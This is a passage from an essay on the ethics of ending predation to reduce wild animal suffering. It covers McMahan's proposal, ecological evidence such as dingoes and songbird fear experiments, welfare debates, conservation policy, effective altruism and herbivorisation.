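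McMahan also notes that some island ecosystems have flourished for long periods without predators that hunt conscious animals. These islands show that an ecosystem can last without such predators, but not that its animals suffer less. The Soay sheep on Hirta, an island off western Scotland, have no predators and nobody manages them. In some winters more than half of them die, mostly of starvation.

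### When smaller predators take over

If people removed only some predators, others might take their place. The science writer Riley Black raised this problem in *Wired* in 2010, using research on dingoes, the wild dogs that are Australia's largest land predators. Dingoes kill foxes and cats and compete with them for food, so foxes and cats may increase where dingoes are removed. Ecologists call an increase in middle-sized predators after the loss of a larger one "mesopredator release".

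Much of the evidence comes from the long fence that Australians built to keep dingoes away from sheep. *Are dingoes a trophic regulator in arid Australia?* compared the mammals on either side of it at three places across 300 kilometres of the Strzelecki Desert. Where dingoes were absent, there were more kangaroos and red foxes but fewer rabbits and dusky hopping-mice. The number of feral cats did not differ. *Top predators as biodiversity regulators* (Letnic, Ritchie and Dickman, 2012) reviewed the wider research and also linked the loss of dingoes to more foxes and fewer small mammals. But the land on the two sides of a fence may differ in other ways, such as how farmers use it.

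An experiment gave a different result. Castle, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Terrestrial mesopredators did not increase after top-predator removal*, followed two fenced areas of Queensland for four to five years while landholders trapped, shot and poisoned the dingoes inside. Foxes, cats and goannas (large lizards) did not increase relative to those outside the fences. This is better evidence about causes than a comparison across a fence, but dingoes fell to undetectable levels at only one of the two sites. Every property at that site also put out poisoned bait, which can also kill foxes and cats, at least twice a year. Researchers had already argued about poison in an earlier dingo study, which *Experiments in no-impact control of dingoes* criticised for drawing conclusions that its data did not support.

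Removing a top predator sometimes lets smaller ones increase, and nobody can yet reliably predict when. This could be worse for prey, because a fox must kill many mice to get as much meat as a dingo gets from one kangaroo. McMahan accepts that losing a predator would bring no benefit if another simply took over its role. Removing every predator at once would avoid this problem, but gradual removal, the more cautious approach, would not.

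### Fear and the pain of being caught

Predators also affect the animals they never catch. Liana Zanette and colleagues tested this in *Perceived Predation Risk Reduces the Number of Offspring Songbirds Produce per Year* (2011). They used netting and electric fences to protect the nests of wild song sparrows in British Columbia from predators. Through the breeding season, they played recordings of predators to some of the birds and recordings of harmless animals to the others. The birds that heard predators produced 40 percent fewer young. They laid fewer eggs, fewer of the eggs hatched, and more of the nestlings died, partly because frightened parents brought them less food. In a later experiment by Marek Allen, Michael Clinchy and Zanette (2022), which ran for three breeding seasons, parents that heard predators produced 53 percent fewer young that survived to join the breeding population.

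These experiments support McMahan's argument by showing a benefit of ending predation that a count of kills leaves out. Without predators, parents would be less frightened, so fewer nestlings would go hungry. But fear also reduced the number of eggs. Without that fear, more young would hatch, and in a habitat that was already full, more of them would die of other causes.

It is harder to find out how much pain a captured animal feels. In laboratory experiments, rats that have just been near a cat react less to painful stimuli, and drugs that block the body's natural opioids remove much of this effect. The explorer David Livingstone wrote that when a lion seized and shook him, he felt a kind of dreaminess, without pain or terror. But the cat was not eating the rats, and Livingstone's companions soon drew the lion away. We can infer little from either case about what an animal feels when hyenas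 eat it alive for ten minutes, like the wildebeest Hans Kruuk described.

Starving takes far longer than being eaten. If the badness of suffering were its intensity multiplied by its duration, ten minutes of being eaten would have to be about 4,000 times as intense as four weeks of hunger to be equally bad. Many people would still choose the four weeks of hunger if they were sure to die at the end either way. Extreme pain may matter more than this formula implies. Anyone who thinks so has a reason to doubt that being eaten is better for prey than starving.

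### Are the lives of prey worth living?

Oscar Horta argues that most wild lives are bad, using the same arithmetic as the invented example but with much larger numbers. Many fish, amphibians and insects lay hundreds or thousands of eggs. In a stable population, only about two of each female's young survive to breed, so nearly all the others die early, many by starving or being eaten. If they can feel by the time they die, Horta argues, most have lived too briefly for anything good to outweigh a painful death.

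The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö took the opposite view in the same forum. He thought wild animals are happy enough, on average, to make up for their terrors, though he called this an intuition. He was counting about 100 billion birds and 50 billion mammals, which was one expert's rough guess. Since he left out fish, frogs and insects, he and Horta could both be right about the animals they had in mind. Horta's conclusion also depends on when feeling begins, because an egg or larva that dies before it can feel anything has not had a bad life.

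In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng modelled whether animals suffer more than they enjoy life. He assumed that enjoyment evolved to reward success and suffering to punish failure, and that strong feelings use energy. Because far more animals fail than succeed, he concluded that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature. In 2019, Zach Groff and Ng found an error in the model, and the conclusion no longer followed once they corrected it. The corrected model implies that each failure should hurt less where failure is more common, because intense suffering uses more energy in total when it happens more often.

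A simplified version shows why the answer could go either way. Suppose nine animals fail for every one that succeeds, and evolution keeps a fixed gap between how success and failure feel while minimising the total resources that feelings use. If the resources a feeling uses rise with the square of its intensity, each success is nine times as intense as each failure, so total enjoyment equals total suffering. If they rise with the cube, each success is only three times as intense, and total suffering is three times total enjoyment. If they rise with the power of 1.5, total enjoyment is nine times total suffering. Nobody knows how the resources used rise with intensity, or whether evolution minimises them in this way.

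The philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit argue in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023) that many wild animals may have much better lives than this debate usually assumes. People notice dramatic deaths and overlook the ordinary pleasures of feeding, exploring and being with other animals. Browning and Veit do not claim to have shown that most wild lives are good. They think both sides are relying on intuition until scientists can measure welfare in the wild. Their suggestion is reasonable for mammals and birds that reach adulthood, but it is less reassuring about newly hatched fish, which may die too soon to experience such pleasures, if they can feel at all.

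David Benatar reached the more pessimistic conclusion that it would be better if no conscious animals existed, and his argument does not depend on early deaths. He imagined a world without predators in which contraceptives in the water kept herbivores from overpopulating. Injury and disease would remain, and because more animals would grow old, more would spend years in pain with nobody to treat their injuries or illnesses. This is good reason to expect a great deal of suffering even without predation. But it does not show that the suffering in an old elk's last years outweighs the good in all its earlier ones. Benatar reaches his conclusion only because he thinks any suffering makes a life not worth starting.

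If Horta is right about most prey, predators may reduce total suffering by keeping prey numbers down, even if their kills are painful. In the invented example, removing predators without controlling births adds 10,000 young to every generation, and 8,000 of them die early. This increase is a strong reason to keep predators if those short lives are bad, but a reason to remove them if most are good. Removing predators could also reduce insect numbers, because a large moose herd strips the trees and plants that insects live on. If insects can suffer, their numbers could matter more than anything that happens to the moose, and whether fewer insects would be better depends on whether an insect's life is worth living.

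## What should be done about predation now, and by a more capable civilization?

Nobody yet knows whether prey would suffer less without predators, but governments and wildlife managers already raise or lower the number of predators when they reintroduce wolves, protect tigers or poison dingoes. McMahan opposes any general attempt to end predation at present but thinks his argument should affect decisions like these.

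### Tigers and conservation policy

McMahan's main example is the Siberian tiger, which he used in "Predators: A Response", his 2010 reply to readers of the *New York Times*, and again in his 2015 chapter. Only a few hundred of these tigers remained, in a region where they had once flourished. McMahan reasoned that because they had been rare for so long, their decline had already done its ecological damage, and losing the rest would change little. Bringing back a much larger population might also carry little ecological risk. If so, people could choose between a large region without tigers and one in which tigers kept killing other animals indefinitely. The suffering of those animals would be a reason to let the tigers die out there, though the value of the species would count against doing so.

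The example does not completely avoid the counterproductivity objection. In *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* (2018), the philosophers Nicolas Delon and Duncan Purves describe the Siberian tiger as both a keystone species, on which much of its ecosystem depends, and an umbrella species, whose protection also benefits others in its habitat. A few hundred tigers cannot control deer numbers across a region they barely occupy, so McMahan may be right about the tiger's keystone role, but he does not consider its umbrella role. If a government protects a forest because tigers live in it, the forest may be lost once the tigers are gone.

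Another predator might also take the tigers' place, which would cancel the gain. Dale Miquelle and colleagues reported in 2005 that wolves in the Russian Far East had become scarce as tigers recovered, so wolves might return if the tigers disappeared.

McMahan also mentions a third choice, letting the species continue in small numbers. That would involve far less predation than full restoration, and it fits Ingmar Persson's advice to proceed piecemeal and avoid irreversible steps. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Persson and Julian Savulescu gave a general reason for such caution, arguing that it is usually much easier to do harm than good, and that the unforeseen effects of large interventions in ecosystems are likely to be mostly bad. If people keep a few hundred tigers, they can later decide to have more of them or none, a choice they lose if the last one dies. A small population may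 still die out by accident or through inbreeding.

Tyler Cowen proposes that conservation policy stop favouring predators, which would need no new technology. Pablo Neira, in a 2023 prize essay at Oxford, describes this as redirecting the money spent on protecting predators and letting them disappear naturally. He adds that people who replant forests could choose vegetation that supports fewer predators. Neira thinks that anyone who gives some weight to the interests of wild animals could accept both steps. But someone who cares about deer might still reject them, either because they value the tiger more or because they expect the deer to starve without it.

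*Preserving predation* (Hampton, Newsome and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, argues that there is no strong ethical justification for giving veterinary treatment to animals injured by predators, as wildlife managers have sometimes done over the past few decades. It argues that predation is an essential ecological process and that interfering with it can conflict with biodiversity, wildness and human interests. This argument is weak against treating a single zebra, since that has almost no effect on an ecosystem, but it is stronger against reducing predation across a whole region. However, the appeal to wildness gives no clear support to restoring tigers either, since releasing them is also interference.

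### Can anyone predict the results?

Delon and Purves agree with McMahan that suffering gives people a reason to prevent it. They also accept his condition in a slightly different form: an intervention is justified only if people can be confident enough that it will not make matters worse. They argue that no large intervention meets this condition now or will meet it in the foreseeable future. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

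1. An ecosystem can settle into any of several regimes, which are states it tends to stay in until some disturbance pushes it past a threshold.
2. Which regime comes next depends on the ecosystem's history and on the species in it, so ecologists often cannot predict it.
3. An ecosystem can absorb more disturbance when several species do the same job, because one can make up for the loss of another.
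4. Turning predators into plant-eaters, or making prey breed less, removes some of this backup and so makes a change of regime more likely.
5. Regimes differ greatly in how much suffering they contain, and nobody has a tested model that predicts how much.
6. So people have no reason to expect a large intervention to reduce suffering rather than increase it.

Climate change makes prediction harder still, because it depends on what people will decide to do over the coming decades.

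Delon and Purves criticize a proposal by the philosopher Kyle Johannsen to edit the genes of animals that have many young so that they have fewer. Johannsen cites a study of wall lizards in which only 48 of 194 young reached sexual maturity. Delon and Purves reply that having many young helps such a species survive disease and loss of habitat, so a species that had fewer might die out. Johannsen would spare the young lizards by developing plants that predators could eat instead. But predators might keep hunting even if they had enough plants to eat, as well-fed cats do.

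Delon and Purves conclude that people don't know what the results would be, which doesn't show that the results would be bad. This conclusion also applies to much of conservation. For example, people who want to move pikas, which are small mountain mammals, to cooler land further north cannot know that the new habitat will stay suitable. Delon and Purves accept this consequence and say that other values can decide the matter. Someone who thinks a healthy ecosystem is good in itself can restore one without knowing how that will affect the total amount of suffering. On this view, the case for restoring the Siberian tiger would succeed by default, because nobody could show that its prey would be better off without it.

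In *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026), a reply in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, Tristan Katz argues that research for some distant future is not enough, because wild animals are suffering now. An earlier version of the argument appears in his doctoral thesis, *The Ethical Implications of Wild Animal Suffering for Conservation and Wildlife Management* (2025). He also argues there that past ecological disasters prove little about efforts to help wild animals. For example, the New Zealanders who released stoats that ate native birds were trying to control rabbits, not to help animals.

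Katz thinks the real danger is irreversible change. He compares species, soils and habitats to Lego pieces, since every piece that people lose reduces what they can build later, when they will know more. He therefore subtracts a penalty from the expected benefit of any intervention:

*V* = *W* − *λ* × *P*

An intervention's score is *W* − *λP*, where *W* is the expected benefit to animals, *λ* is the risk of irreversible ecological change, and *P* is the value of the future options that such a change would destroy. Suppose *P* is 1,000 units of welfare. A vaccine with an expected benefit of 20 and a 1 percent risk scores 20 − 10 = 10. Removing every predator, with an expected benefit of 200 and a 50 percent risk, scores 200 − 500 = −300. According to Faunalytics' *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?*, the published article adds a second penalty for any serious disturbance, because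 disturbed ecosystems tend to fill with animals that breed fast and die young.

Katz agrees with his opponents that humans should not eradicate most predator species in the foreseeable future. He would start by vaccinating animals against long and painful diseases such as mange, and by eliminating parasites that play little role in their ecosystems. One such parasite is the warble fly, whose larvae burrow under the skin of cattle and deer. Farmers have largely rid their herds of it without obvious ecological harm. He would try riskier methods in cities, or on islands from which their effects could not easily spread.

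These examples show that some large interventions don't cause ecological disasters, but they don't show that animals end up better off, since vaccinated animals still die of other causes. If the vaccine lets a population grow by a fifth while each female has as many young as before, a fifth more young will die early in every generation, and early deaths must be on average a sixth less bad to keep their total harm the same. Katz expects an improvement because he would remove the worst cause of death first. That is plausible for mange but much less so for predation, because starvation might replace it.

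The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Delon and Purves recommend adaptive management, in which people try an intervention on a small scale, measure the results and adjust before expanding it. They doubt that this could solve a global problem, because people can learn little about connected ecosystems from an experiment on rodents isolated on a mountain. Katz answers that isolated trials can at least test the technology. He is more convincing about disease than about predation, because a rabies vaccine works much the same way in any fox, whereas the effect of removing a predator depends on the other species around it.

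### Effective altruism and the killing of Cecil

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find where effort does the most good. Its best-known statement on predation was a failure. The philosophers William MacAskill, who had helped found the movement, and Amanda Askell published it as an article on the news site Quartz in September 2015, two months after an American dentist shot a famous lion called Cecil in Zimbabwe. The headline called killing wild predators "the most ethical choice", and the article argued that Cecil's death had spared the many animals he would have eaten.

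The Verge reported in *Killing off wild predators is a stupid idea* that several readers assumed it was satire. The biologist PZ Myers replied on Freethought Blogs, in *I am horrified at what goes on in philosophy departments, personally* (2015), that predation maintains biodiversity and that forests get phosphorus from the salmon that bears kill. This objection has little force against McMahan, who would not act until people could avoid such damage, but it has more against a proposal to start shooting lions.

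MacAskill soon said that publishing the article had been a mistake. He objected that Quartz's headline and framing didn't match the content, but he also urged other effective altruists not to follow his example. He still considered wild animal suffering important, but thought it was too hard to make progress on and too strange to most people for the movement to promote.

Effective altruists usually compare causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability, which means how much good extra effort would do. Predation is large in scale and neglected. Bruers, Davis and colleagues (2024) say in *Nature without Suffering* that it kills 55 percent of land vertebrates, more than any other cause. The figure comes from a compilation of recorded deaths, many of them among animals that scientists were tracking, so it probably leaves out most of the young that die soon after birth. The difficulty is tractability,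 and Delon and Purves noted in 2018 that Animal Charity Evaluators, which advises donors, did not recommend prioritizing wild animal suffering for this reason.

That changed once donors could pay for research instead of interventions. In 2020, Animal Charity Evaluators named Wild Animal Initiative one of its top charities. Wild Animal Initiative funds and carries out studies of how wild animals fare, aiming to make their welfare an established academic subject. It does not try to remove predators. Animal Ethics, which Oscar Horta helped to found, mainly publishes educational material, including some on vaccinating wild animals. Neira credits it with the idea of replanting land with vegetation that supports fewer predators. *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications* (Sandler and Palmer, 2025) contrasts this movement's concern for individual animals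 with conservation's traditional concern for species, ecological communities and processes.

There are good reasons to study other causes of suffering before predators. A vaccine, for example, harms no predator and threatens no admired species, and people can stop using it if it fails. Research on how animals die would also help settle whether prey need rescuing from predators at all. A contributor to a discussion of *Improving wild animal welfare reliably* on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested working through the causes of suffering in a population from the most severe to the mildest, but noted that the most severe cause may be too rare to be worth the money.

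McMahan responds to the broader objection that any effort spent on predation would do more good if spent on human poverty or war. He says that no individual is usually required to make large sacrifices for any one of these causes, so someone who works on a less important one does nothing wrong. He also points to the vast number of animals involved. But he concedes that relieving human misery seems more important at present, partly because people can be more confident of succeeding.

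### Changing predators or ending them

A more capable civilization might be able to end predation without the damage that critics fear, but it would have to choose a method. McMahan's 2010 essay names two methods, making carnivores extinct and turning them into herbivores (herbivorisation). David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, had already compared the two in *Reprogramming Predators* (2009). Erler preferred changing carnivores to eliminating them.

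*Nature without Suffering*, which Pearce wrote with five others, is the fullest defence of herbivorisation. It points out that evolution has already turned meat-eaters into plant-eaters. The giant panda descends from meat-eaters, and every plant-eating land vertebrate descends from predatory fish. Scientists have also bred voles to be more carnivorous, which suggests that people could breed other animals to be less so. Living lions would stay as they are, but each new generation would be born slightly better suited to eating plants, with different teeth, jaws, guts and desires. The tools might include selective breeding, new AI systems and gene drives, which are genetic changes that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit instead of about half.

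The paper compares herbivorisation with several alternatives:

| Method | What happens to predators | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painless killing | They die before they breed | Protects prey soonest | Ends good lives and is hard to undo |
| Sterilisation | They live on but have no young | Gentler than killing | Hard to undo |
| Separation | They eat substitute meat in their own reserves | Keeps the species | Costly, and restricts movement |
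| Robot prey | They hunt robots that dispense cultured meat | Lets them go on hunting | Needs constant maintenance |
| Herbivorisation | Their descendants eat plants | Keeps the lineage | Slow |

In *Painlessly Killing Predators*, Ben Bramble argues that painless killing would be preferable to herbivorisation, partly because it would be faster. Bruers and colleagues report another of his reasons, which is that predators might become depressed if their young grew up so unlike them. They reply that a bear would surely mind more if someone killed its cubs than if the cubs ate more plants than usual.

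This is a fair answer, but the objection that gene drives are too slow is more serious. The scientists who proposed using them in the wild estimated that a change could take decades or centuries to spread through a long-lived species, and predators would go on killing all that time. Bruers and colleagues would use robot prey in the meantime. They could also have argued that a change over centuries would leave time to notice mistakes and stop. If people killed all the wolves in a year, the deer would multiply before anyone had learned how to manage them.

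Their main argument for herbivorisation is that it preserves biodiversity and other environmental values, which they think would also win it more democratic support. They add that it is easier to reverse than extinction, since people who could turn wolves into plant-eaters could probably turn them back. But turning the wolves back might not restore everything around them. Delon and Purves observe that a second gene drive could overwrite the first without undoing its ecological side effects. For example, if a plant had died out because too many animals ate it, making the wolves hunt again would not bring it back.

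Bruers and colleagues also claim that herbivorisation would last without human supervision, at least until meat-eating evolved again. But they rely on fertility control to relieve the pressure on vegetation, and people might have to keep administering it. Herbivorisation would preserve more than extinction because the lineage would survive, but it would end the hunting that Casal and Rolston admire. McMahan himself doubts whether a lion that ate grass would still be a lion.

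### Spreading nature beyond Earth

Bruers and colleagues imagine aliens whose planet never had predators engineering some of their animals to hunt the others. They expect people to find this horrifying, and suggest that predation on Earth is no better just because it is familiar. The comparison is imperfect, because the aliens cause suffering, while humans who leave lions alone only fail to prevent it. But humans who took wild animals to other planets would be causing suffering, as the aliens do.

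In "The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering" (2015), Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, warned that humans might multiply the suffering of wild animals by making other planets habitable, deliberately sending microbes to lifeless ones, or running computer simulations of nature detailed enough to contain minds that suffer. He considers this one of the greatest dangers. He thought the most useful thing to do now was to spread concern for wild animals, so that people who gained these powers would use them well.

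MacAskill returns to wild animals in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which defends longtermism, the view that positively influencing the far future is a key moral priority of our time. He finds it plausible, though uncertain, that the average wild animal's life is worse than no life at all. If so, he writes, human expansion has been good from the animals' point of view, because it has left fewer of them. More generally, he advises a civilization to keep its options open and avoid fixing its values permanently before it has had time to examine them.

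Most objections to ending predation on Earth do not apply to keeping predators off a lifeless planet. No species would be lost, and Dworkin observed that few people think it important to create new ones. No animals there have a claim to be left alone. The counterproductivity objection also disappears if people bring no animals, since there would be none to starve. McMahan's view implies a stronger reason not to bring predators there than to end predation on Earth, because anyone who brought them would be causing their prey to suffer. Someone who thinks most wild lives are good could still want to fill the planet with animals, but would have to explain why those animals should include predators.

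Another reason to wait is that it keeps choices reversible. A civilization that leaves a planet empty can settle animals there later, but once microbes have spread through an ocean, nobody may be able to remove them, and they might eventually evolve into animals that suffer. On Earth, the same principle supports keeping predators for now, even though they will continue to harm the animals they eat. If predation would otherwise continue for a million years, another century spent deciding is only 0.01 percent of that time. This assumes that people will still be able to act afterwards. If civilization collapsed first, predation would continue for the whole million years.
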